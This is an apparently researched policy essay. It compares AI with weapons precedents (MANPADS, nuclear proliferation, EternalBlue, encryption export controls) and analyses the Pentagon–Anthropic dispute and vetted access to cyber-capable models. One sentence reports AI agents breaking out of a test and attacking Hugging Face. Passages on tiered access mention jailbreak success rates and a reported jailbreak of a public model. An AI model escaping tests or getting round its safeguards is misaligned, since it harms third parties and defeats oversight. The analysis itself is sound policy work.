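The closest real equivalent to the rocket launcher in the AI comparison is the shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, or MANPADS (man-portable air-defence system). One person can carry it, and one shot can kill everyone on an airliner. Armed groups have obtained these missiles even though the public can't buy them. The Arms Control Association's *MANPADS at a Glance* lists 59 non-state groups that have or probably have them. The US State Department has warned that thousands are on the black market, according to AVweb's *State Department Warns Of Missile Threat*.

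Many of the missiles came from governments. The journalist Steve Coll writes in *Ghost Wars* that the CIA gave Afghan fighters between 2,000 and 2,500 American Stinger missiles in the 1980s, and that about 600 were still missing in 1996. Looters emptied the Libyan government's stores during the 2011 war. OCCRP's *A Disturbing Market in Illegal Surface to Air Missiles Grows Worldwide* reports that UN investigators identified Iran as the most likely source of missiles on a ship intercepted off Yemen in 2013. A strict ban on public ownership couldn't prevent any of this, because the states that were allowed to have the missiles gave them away or lost them.

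Counts of the attacks on civilian aircraft differ. AVweb reports State Department figures of 40 aircraft hit since 1975, with 28 crashes and more than 800 deaths. RAND researcher Zeigler (2020) gives more than 60 aircraft and more than 1,000 deaths for a longer period starting in the same year, or a little over 20 deaths a year worldwide. Nearly all the attacks took place in war zones, and most of the victims were in smaller aircraft. FAS's *Man-Portable Air Defense System (MANPADS) Proliferation* cites US congressional researchers who counted five attacks on large civilian jets, two of which killed everyone on board.

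Large aircraft sometimes survive a missile hit. In November 2003 a missile struck the wing of a DHL cargo jet over Baghdad, and the crew landed it safely, according to NBAA (2011), an American business aviation group. In March 2007 a missile brought down a cargo plane over Mogadishu and killed its crew of 11. When his report was published in January 2020, Zeigler knew of no attempt on a civilian aircraft since 2007.

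Shooting down a plane can, however, lead to far more deaths than those on board. In 1994, attackers shot down a plane carrying the presidents of Rwanda and Burundi. The crash killed about a dozen people, and within hours extremists in Rwanda began a genocide.

Many armed groups have had these missiles but have killed few airline passengers with them, probably in part because most want the missiles for something else. FAS notes that insurgents value them against attack helicopters, and a group with only three missiles may prefer to keep them for the helicopters that are bombing it. The missiles also need special batteries, which deteriorate in storage.

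Governments have tried to recover or destroy the missiles. In the 1990s the CIA bought Stingers from Afghan commanders for roughly $80,000 to $150,000 each, by Coll's account. Since 2003 the State Department has helped other countries destroy more than 32,500 missiles that were surplus, badly guarded or illegally held, according to Defense Daily. These efforts were less successful in Libya, where American officials estimated that the old regime had acquired about 20,000 missiles. By early 2012 they and the Libyans had secured about 5,000. Allied bombing had destroyed others, but nobody knew how many had left the country.

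It's hard to say how many attacks these programmes prevented. Attacks on civilian aircraft have fallen, but several of the wars in which they happened have also ended. Many of the destroyed missiles were in government stores that thieves might never have reached. The programmes probably helped by leaving fewer missiles to fire, but they didn't remove the threat. Small Arms Survey's *Persistent Perils* reports that armed groups in the Middle East and North Africa still acquire and use these missiles.

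For AI, the most useful finding is that the number of dangerous people who have a weapon can be a poor predictor of how often they use it against the public. This partly supports the view that open-weight models will lead to fewer attacks than you would expect from the number of downloads. But armed groups usually have territory, leaders and political aims, which give them reasons to hold back, while someone with a grudge who acts alone using an AI model may have none of these.

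The programmes to recover missiles have no good equivalent for model weights. When the CIA bought a Stinger, the seller had one fewer, but someone who sold it a model's weights could keep a copy, and the payment might encourage more people to offer theirs. Governments could still use similar programmes for physical things an attacker needs alongside a model, such as samples of dangerous pathogens.

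### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that by the 1970s there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. More than 60 years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed. Other countries, including Sweden, South Korea and Brazil, started and then stopped work that could have led to a bomb.

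In his 1981 paper *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a few more nuclear powers might be a good thing. He thought that wars often start because leaders expect to win with few losses, and that nuclear weapons make that mistake very difficult. A leader doesn't need a careful estimate of the enemy's strength to see that losing several cities would outweigh anything an invasion could gain. A state needs only enough bombs that some would survive a surprise attack, even if its enemy has more. Waltz thought this would restrain weak and unpopular governments as well, since even a brutal ruler wants to stay alive and in power.

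Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly, so that each new nuclear state and its neighbours had time to adjust, and he was writing only about governments. People who use his reasoning to support wide access to AI have to extend it from perhaps 20 states to billions of people, most of whom could act anonymously and have no cities to threaten with retaliation.

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that Waltz treats each state as one sensible person. In practice, large military organisations manage the bombs, and their officers have their own interests, follow routines that don't fit new situations and hide mistakes. Sagan argued that deterrence is stable only if states that have the bomb don't attack rivals still building one, both sides keep weapons that can survive a first strike, and nobody launches a weapon by accident or without permission. He thought armed forces left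 to themselves would often fail to meet these conditions, especially in countries where civilians have little control over the military.

Sagan's best evidence comes from accidents in the United States, which had more money and experience than any new nuclear power would have. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis when a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear. The sabotage alarm that followed was wrongly wired at a base in Wisconsin, where it set off the signal for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them on the runway. In 1979, warning screens showed a huge Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system.

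Waltz could answer that none of these accidents led to a nuclear explosion, let alone a war. More than one country has had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no one has used them in war in that time. That is encouraging, but 77 years is a short record for such a rare event. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 3.8% every year, there would have been about a one in 20 chance of avoiding one for all 77 years. India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs. Sagan's supporters can argue that the bombs failed to prevent that war, though Waltz's can reply that they kept it small.

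Sagan's argument applies to AI more easily than Waltz's. AI developers are also organisations that handle something dangerous under pressure, and their safety measures fail too, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. If every new holder is another organisation that can make mistakes, this is a reason not to distribute AI widely, but it is equally a reason not to trust a single developer to avoid mistakes.

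Waltz's reasoning might apply to a few governments or companies that have equally strong AI and can identify and punish an attacker. Even then, AI may not provide the certainty he relied on. A general knows roughly what a nuclear bomb will do to a city, but a government that launches a cyberattack can persuade itself that the damage will stay small or that its own defences will hold.

Kennedy's failed forecast about nuclear weapons shows that powerful technologies don't always spread. Many countries could have built a bomb but chose not to, partly because they had an ally's protection or had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Building a bomb also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and the treaty's inspectors can monitor the plants that make these materials. Chip controls could similarly slow new AI developers, but they don't limit the copying of a model that is already public.

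### Software flaws and attack tools

Programmers have disagreed since at least the early 1990s about what to do when someone finds a flaw in widely used software. Supporters of full disclosure wanted to publish every detail at once. They argued that software companies ignored private warnings for months and that criminals might already know about the flaw. Their opponents said publication gave instructions to thousands of people who couldn't have found the flaw themselves. Many researchers now tell the company first and publish after a deadline. Project Zero, a security team at Google, popularized a 90-day deadline.

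Researchers have tested both sides' claims, and both are partly right. In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang found that disclosing flaws put pressure on companies to repair them. Once a flaw was public, a company that hadn't yet repaired it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment.

But disclosure also helps attackers. In their 2012 study *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș searched data from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that weren't yet public. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for ten months on average before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. A few skilled groups had probably used the flaws against chosen targets before disclosure let almost anyone exploit them.

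In 2015, Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham used records of attacks on company networks to compare publishing a software flaw immediately with telling the software company first. When researchers published immediately, attacks started sooner and reached more of the companies, but the total number of attacks didn't change. The effect was larger when researchers were reporting many flaws at once and security staff had more repairs to deal with. If that still holds, many flaws found by AI at once could be more dangerous than the same number spread over several years.

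Fixing a flaw can reveal it to attackers, who can compare the old program with the new one to see what changed. In a 2006 study, Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar found that attacks jumped when a company fixed a flaw that had been secret until then, and gradually declined afterwards. People who haven't installed the fix are therefore less safe for a while.

The clearest example is EternalBlue, a tool that the American National Security Agency developed and kept secret. It used a flaw in Windows to take over computers. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. American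 and British officials blamed North Korea for the attack. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in another attack, NotPetya, which cost companies around the world billions of dollars.

EternalBlue is a better guide to AI cyber capabilities than any of the physical weapons. The NSA kept the tool secret but lost it, as governments had lost missiles in Libya, and anyone could then copy it within hours. Even two states with skilled hackers of their own found it useful, so publication can help sophisticated adversaries as well as beginners. The patch was also easy to copy, but it protected only the computers whose owners had installed it. Two months was enough time for a careful company to install it, but not for many hospitals.

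Keeping a software flaw secret is more useful when other people are unlikely to find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 secret flaws and the programs that exploited them. The flaws stayed usable for almost seven years on average, and outsiders found only about 6% of them in a year. At that rate, many of the flaws that defenders repaired would never have harmed anyone. AI may have made this estimate out of date if people who use the same model tend to find the same flaws. Secrecy would then protect software for less time, and repairs would be more useful.

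Publishing an AI model that finds software flaws still differs from publishing a single flaw, because no repair will end the model's usefulness to attackers. Someone who finds a flaw can warn the one company that has to fix it, and once users have installed the repair, the published details are almost harmless. A model that finds flaws can be used on any program, including programs that nobody has written yet, so its developer can't warn every software company about the flaws that strangers will later find with it.

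Finished attack tools are closer to a model in this respect, because people can reuse them. Security professionals have published hundreds of them so that companies can test their defences. Metasploit, a free collection that first appeared in 2003, lets a tester run many known attacks without writing any code, and criminals can use it too. Fortra sells Cobalt Strike, which controls computers after a break-in, only to approved customers, but criminals have used pirated copies for years.

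Fortra and Microsoft went to court in 2023 for permission to shut down servers that ran pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. Two years later, Fortra said the number of unauthorised copies it could see had fallen by 80%. The count is the company's own, and some criminals may have switched to another tool, but it suggests that defenders can limit the use of software they can't recall. The shutdowns were possible because Cobalt Strike has to communicate with a server that investigators can find. A downloaded AI model can run on its owner's computer and search for software flaws without contacting anyone, so investigators may be unable to detect it until the attack begins.

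In 2020 the security researcher Paul Litvak looked for 129 published attack tools in samples of malicious software. Criminals and state hackers had used many of them but had mostly avoided those that required a deeper understanding of how they worked. That difficulty has limited the harm from public tools so far, but it would protect much less against an attacker with an AI agent that could learn to use them.

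## Who may hold AI if it counts as a weapon

People who call AI a weapon usually want to keep it away from the public. But governments also decide which companies may make a weapon and who may buy it. Contractors run the laboratories that design America's nuclear warheads, yet they may not keep the warheads or sell them to customers of their choice. If advanced AI belongs in the same category, that is a reason for the government to control Anthropic and OpenAI as well as to limit public access.

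### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of them but still refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

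The company had different reasons for its two red lines. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model might remove the objection about weapons, but it would make the one about surveillance more serious.

On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that buying from Anthropic is dangerous and the second that the military needs Claude.

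Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even outside defence. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" and restricts autonomous weapons and surveillance only where law or the department's own policy already does. Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to limit what the Pentagon could do with AI.

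### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, and that Anthropic didn't meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

Her ruling relied partly on how the military uses Claude. Once Anthropic hands over a finished model, the company can't see what the military asks, change the model or switch it off. The red lines were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Officials had also kept negotiating. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

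On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the majority didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that the second law doesn't require one. The judges wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

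The majority pointed out that Claude had refused some researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and it thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear a refusal in the middle of an operation. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem, so the incident is weak evidence about the military version. The general worry about refusals is stronger, because Anthropic trains the model and could train a later version to refuse more. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

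On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that companies will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and by 20 November the court hadn't decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but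 the September ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using it.

Both courts were interpreting laws about government purchasing, so neither had to decide whether AI is a weapon. The appeals court's reasoning could apply equally to a company that sold the army radios with a setting the army couldn't change. The comparison has still come up in the case. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon in November by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced models pose.

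### From nuclear weapons to state control

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made the best-known version of this argument during the dispute. Gruber (2026) quotes him as saying that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy the company. To the extent that AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, Thompson thinks Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the military. He also objects that unelected private executives would control a main source of national power.

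The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which signed the industry letter for open weights, makes a similar point in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*. The essay imagines a world in which a company named McBombalds developed the atomic bomb and keeps its own arsenal, while its executives assure everyone that they can be trusted. It says that we are in that world if Anthropic's beliefs about AI are true, but admits that the right response isn't obvious.

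These writers are right that a developer can't easily tell the public that its product may be as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal and then expect a government to treat its terms of service like any other software company's. But their conclusion doesn't follow as directly as they suggest.

According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), Thompson was describing what powerful states do and wasn't endorsing the Pentagon's conduct. A prediction that a government will crush a rival doesn't show that it should. Amodei's remark about nuclear weapons was about selling chips to a rival country. The Claude models of February 2026 gave Anthropic nothing like an arsenal, and Lin found that the company had no switch to disable the military's copies.

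The nuclear precedent also supports setting the rules by legislation rather than by an ultimatum like Hegseth's, which gave one company three days to comply. Congress banned private ownership of nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, after months of public argument over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. A law like that applies to every company and lets courts check whether officials follow it.

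Dwarkesh Patel, whose comparison of AI with industrialisation is the main alternative to Thompson's, agrees with part of the state's case. In his essay on the dispute, Patel says that as Defense Secretary he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms too. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's satellite internet if Musk decided that a war lacked Congress's approval. No army can depend on a supplier that might switch off its equipment, even if the supplier's condition sounds reasonable.

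Patel objects to the government going from refusing to buy from a company to destroying it. He writes that if Anthropic may not decline to sell a service it finds immoral, America no longer has truly private companies and would be copying the Chinese system it hopes to beat. He also denies that winning an election entitles a leader to everyone's help in violating citizens' rights. Elected officials are more accountable than Amodei, as Hegseth's defenders could reply, but that doesn't give them the power to punish a supplier for refusing to sell.

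Patel doubts that a company's refusal can achieve much. He estimates that America has 100 million security cameras. Having an AI model look at one frame from each camera every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year, at 1,000 tokens (the small pieces of data a model processes) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens. At the rate he expects AI to get cheaper, that would fall to about $300 million after two years. He thinks open-weight models will be good enough for this by 2028, so if the leading companies refused, a government could run a free model instead.

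The state can use open weights too, which is a problem for people who expect them to restrain it. A downloaded model has no terms of service, so the army can use it as freely as a dissident can, and the state already has the cameras and the police. The best reply comes from Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. He wants developers to design systems that have no "head that the state can point a gun at", as Reason quotes him. Open weights protect existing users in this way, since officials can't take a model away from them by threatening its developer, but officials can still use the same model for surveillance.

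Patel rejects giving either companies or the government full control of AI. According to *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), a summary of his essay, he relies on competition between several developers and on political norms, like the taboo since 1945 on using nuclear weapons. His approach would have to depend mainly on the norms, because competition can also help a government find a more willing supplier, as the Pentagon's deal with OpenAI shows.

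### A right to own AI

In the United States, people can also use the weapon label to argue for the opposite policy. The Second Amendment protects "the right of the people to keep and bear arms". If AI is an arm, the argument goes, citizens have a right to own it.

This is an advocate's argument, and no court is known to have accepted it for an AI model. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court said the Second Amendment extends to weapons that didn't exist when it was written. The court used an eighteenth-century definition of arms that included "armour of defence", which might support a claim by someone who uses AI to protect a computer. But the court was discussing weapons a person can carry. It also said that the amendment protects weapons in common use for lawful purposes, and that governments may ban "dangerous and unusual" ones.

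The legal scholar Dan Terzian argued in *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms* (2013) that robotic weapons can count as arms and that the right to bear arms shouldn't be limited to things people can hold in their hands. But a security robot is a much more familiar kind of weapon than an AI model, which is a file of numbers used mostly for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

The argument also works best for the least dangerous models. Under *Heller*, a model that resembled a common pistol would have the strongest claim to protection, while one that resembled a nuclear bomb would surely count as dangerous and unusual. A model that only teaches algebra wouldn't be an arm. Even if a court accepted the argument, the right would limit only the government, so Anthropic wouldn't have to publish its weights, just as the existing right doesn't require a gunmaker to sell anyone a rifle.

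A "right to compute" would protect private access to AI without comparing it to guns. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, covers the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes, including hardware, software and machine learning. State and local governments may restrict these only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state politicians, has adopted a model version for other states. New Hampshire lawmakers have proposed adding such a right to their state constitution.

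The Montana law would make it hard for the state to ban people from running an open-weight model at home. But it protects only lawful uses, and it lists some compelling interests that can justify restrictions, such as stopping fraud and harmful deepfakes. Preventing an epidemic would very probably qualify too. The law can't stop Congress from restricting AI, because a valid federal law overrides a state one.

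### When encryption was a munition

The closest precedent for treating software as a weapon is encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, the United States kept most encryption software on its Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles. Americans could use strong encryption within the country but needed a State Department licence to export it. Posting encryption software online could count as exporting it, because foreigners could download it.

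Companies could usually get permission only for weak versions, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days using idle time on other people's computers.

The rules were hard to enforce and sometimes absurd. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book. The government did not treat books as munitions, so anyone could mail a copy to Europe, where a reader could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

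Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented and its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995, and the following year a federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment, since programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. President Clinton then moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, but Bernstein still needed a licence, so he continued the case.

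In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein, two to one. It objected that officials could refuse a licence at their own discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a judge. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which set the panel's opinion aside, although people who support open weights often cite it as a final victory. In January 2000, before any rehearing, the Commerce Department relaxed the rules so that people could publish encryption source code after notifying the government. A court eventually dismissed Bernstein's suit, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

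Business pressure probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuit. Online shopping needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were selling it while American firms couldn't export theirs. The same pressure exists in AI, where Chinese laboratories publish models that American companies would like to compete with.

Other courts have since given source code only partial protection. In 2000, an appeals court in Ohio agreed that source code is speech. The next year, an appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the code was functional as well as expressive. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code because people can learn little by reading billions of them, whereas a mathematician could learn Bernstein's method by reading his code.

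Law professor Alan Rozenshtein made this argument in a 2024 Lawfare article, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He doesn't always side with the government. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists him among those who filed briefs on Anthropic's side. These positions are consistent, because a company can have a right to criticise the Pentagon without having a right to publish dangerous model weights. A court could still disagree with him, for instance if a researcher published weights as part of a scientific paper.

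The precedent from nuclear weapons is less encouraging for publishers. In 1979 a federal judge overrode the usual protection for speech and stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information.

Wide access to AI may also turn out less well than wide access to encryption did. Strong encryption hides what criminals are planning, but it can't break into a hospital's network or help anyone make a pathogen. As it spread, the government lost some of its ability to read other people's messages, as it had feared, and everyone got safer banking. A model that finds software flaws would give the public a tool for both attack and defence.

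### Export rules for weights and chips

The United States has come close to controlling AI weights as it once controlled encryption. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of some of the most powerful closed models, those whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted all open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

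The exemption meant that the rule protected secrets without forbidding publication. A developer would have needed permission to send its weights to one customer abroad, but not to publish them worldwide. This makes more sense if the rule was meant to stop theft and quiet transfers without starting another *Bernstein* case than if its only purpose was to keep the weights from adversaries. The exemption also reflected how little controlling a closed model achieves when a better one is freely available.

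In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. That left no general licence requirement aimed at model weights. Published software is mostly outside the export regulations anyway, so an American company can post a model for anyone to download. The arms-export rules can still cover software made for a particular weapon, such as missile guidance software, so American law can treat one AI system as part of a weapon without treating every language model that way.

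Chips remain under much tighter control. Since October 2022 companies have needed a US licence to sell China the most advanced AI processors, and the government has revised the limits several times. The Commerce Department used to presume it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, but in January 2026 it began reviewing applications case by case. Amodei attacked that decision at Davos. Customs officers can inspect shipments of processors, but borders do little to stop software, as the book of PGP code showed.

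## Arrangements between full release and closed control

A developer has options between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model to itself. It can offer everyone a model that writes programs but refuses to attack networks. It can let a power company's security team do things that an anonymous customer can't, or give defenders the model a few months before the public. Governments can require such arrangements, or they can leave models unregulated and restrict the other things an attacker needs.

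| Arrangement | Whom it can stop | Whom it may shut out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Opportunistic attackers who can't pass the checks | Small organisations and volunteers | The developer |
| Defender-first window | Attackers with no substitute, until the window closes | Defenders outside the chosen group | The developer, sometimes under government pressure |
| Mandatory testing | Developers whose models fail | Developers who can't afford the tests | A government or testing body |
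| Tiered rules for open weights | People without research credentials | Independent researchers | Developers now, public institutes under some proposals |
| Early copies for the government | Nobody directly | Private defenders and other countries | The government and the developer |
| Controls on materials, stronger defences | Attackers, whichever model they use | Small laboratories that can't meet the rules | Legislators and regulators |

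### Vetted access to hacking functions

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access OpenAI had by May 2026. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Defenders who passed OpenAI's vetting got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which wasn't meant to be much more capable but refused even fewer requests.

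OpenAI illustrates its levels of access with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. If a user asks for a program that exploits the flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a harmless check instead. For a vetted user, it writes the program and a test server to try it on, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber will aim the program at a live website. A request to do that doesn't prove that the user owns the website, so OpenAI has to rely on verifying the user, agreeing on what the work covers and monitoring for misuse. It also requires logins that resist phishing, because a criminal who stole an approved account would gain the same access as its owner.

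In August OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into two tiers. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber filters OpenAI normally runs around it, and Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber for more advanced work, such as confirming that an attack succeeds. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced hacking functions of the stronger GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers first and to Blue customers later.

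Vetting should stop most opportunistic attackers, who have no employer or security record to show, but they can still try to trick the ordinary version. In tests described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its rules on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. In practice, OpenAI has further filters behind the model and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

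The same caution also hinders defenders. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

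Other defenders never get access. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, points out that companies with large security budgets depend on free software that independent maintainers look after. The companies get the restricted model, while the maintainers have to deal with the flaws that other people's tools discover. Even with access, maintainers might not be able to afford to use the model. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to search the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and prepared patches for 948 potential issues at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per issue, which few volunteers could pay.

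OpenAI has tried to reach these people in other ways. It did the Linux search for free, and it gives selected maintainers of critical projects security tools and credits. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that its partners, including Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare, can use the models on a customer's behalf without giving the customer access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. This could help many organisations that would never have applied. But a maintainer still depends on OpenAI to select the right project, and a hospital may have to hire one of the partners.

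Public bodies have obtained access too. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, Ukraine's digital ministry, the EU's cyber security agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. European officials used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed that 95% were genuine. Vetted access can therefore produce useful reports for people outside the biggest technology companies.

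OpenAI decides who qualifies, considering an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Cisco can show this much more easily than a school's only technician can. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations testing Astra's full hacking functions, and that it regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue. Outsiders would have trouble finding out if OpenAI had rejected an applicant for commercial reasons, though this doesn't show that it has.

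### Mythos Preview and the window that didn't close

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave selected defenders access first. This approach works only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute for the model. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes the recipients as a fixed set of critical infrastructure companies. The launch partners in Project Glasswing included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Mozilla used the model to repair Firefox, and Anthropic donated money and usage credits for security work.

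The US government soon became involved in decisions about access to Anthropic's model. Happe and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report from April that the White House opposed the company's plan to give more organisations the model. On 2 June the administration ordered the creation of a clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release.

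A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos. When someone asked it about a risky topic in cyber security, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The public therefore got the model without the abilities that had made Anthropic restrict it. For hacking, the temporary restriction had become vetted access with no end date.

On 12 June Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The government responded with export controls that applied to all foreign nationals, and complying was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew both Fable and Mythos entirely. When all access goes through a single point of control, the wrong person may get in, but an official can also cut off every defender at once by ordering it shut.

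### Anthropic's three proposals and testing before release

Amodei made three proposals in the July post in which he denied wanting a ban on open weights. The United States should stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and crack down on smuggling. It should also act against industrial-scale distillation. Safety testing should be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

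The first two are mainly meant to stop authoritarian governments from overtaking the United States. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), Mishcon de Reya considers chip controls the only realistically enforceable option, since chips are scarce and officials can trace them. The firm sees more difficulty with distillation, because the strongest legal claim is probably breach of contract, and a contract doesn't bind a company that never agreed to it. It also thinks that an industry facing lawsuits over training on allegedly pirated books needs to explain why it objects to other people copying its outputs.

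To address the threat from criminals and terrorists, Amodei proposes testing models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He wants to use the results to determine whether open models are more dangerous. He argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models wouldn't affect criminals and terrorists, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

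Testing can prevent a release only if someone has the power to block a model that fails, and Amodei's post doesn't say what result should lead to that. The same result could also lead to different decisions for open and closed models. If a model gives good advice about pathogens, the developer of a closed model can add a filter and keep it up to date, but users of an open-weight model can remove any filter. A rule that treats both developers alike might therefore block more open-weight releases, even if the regulator doesn't oppose openness.

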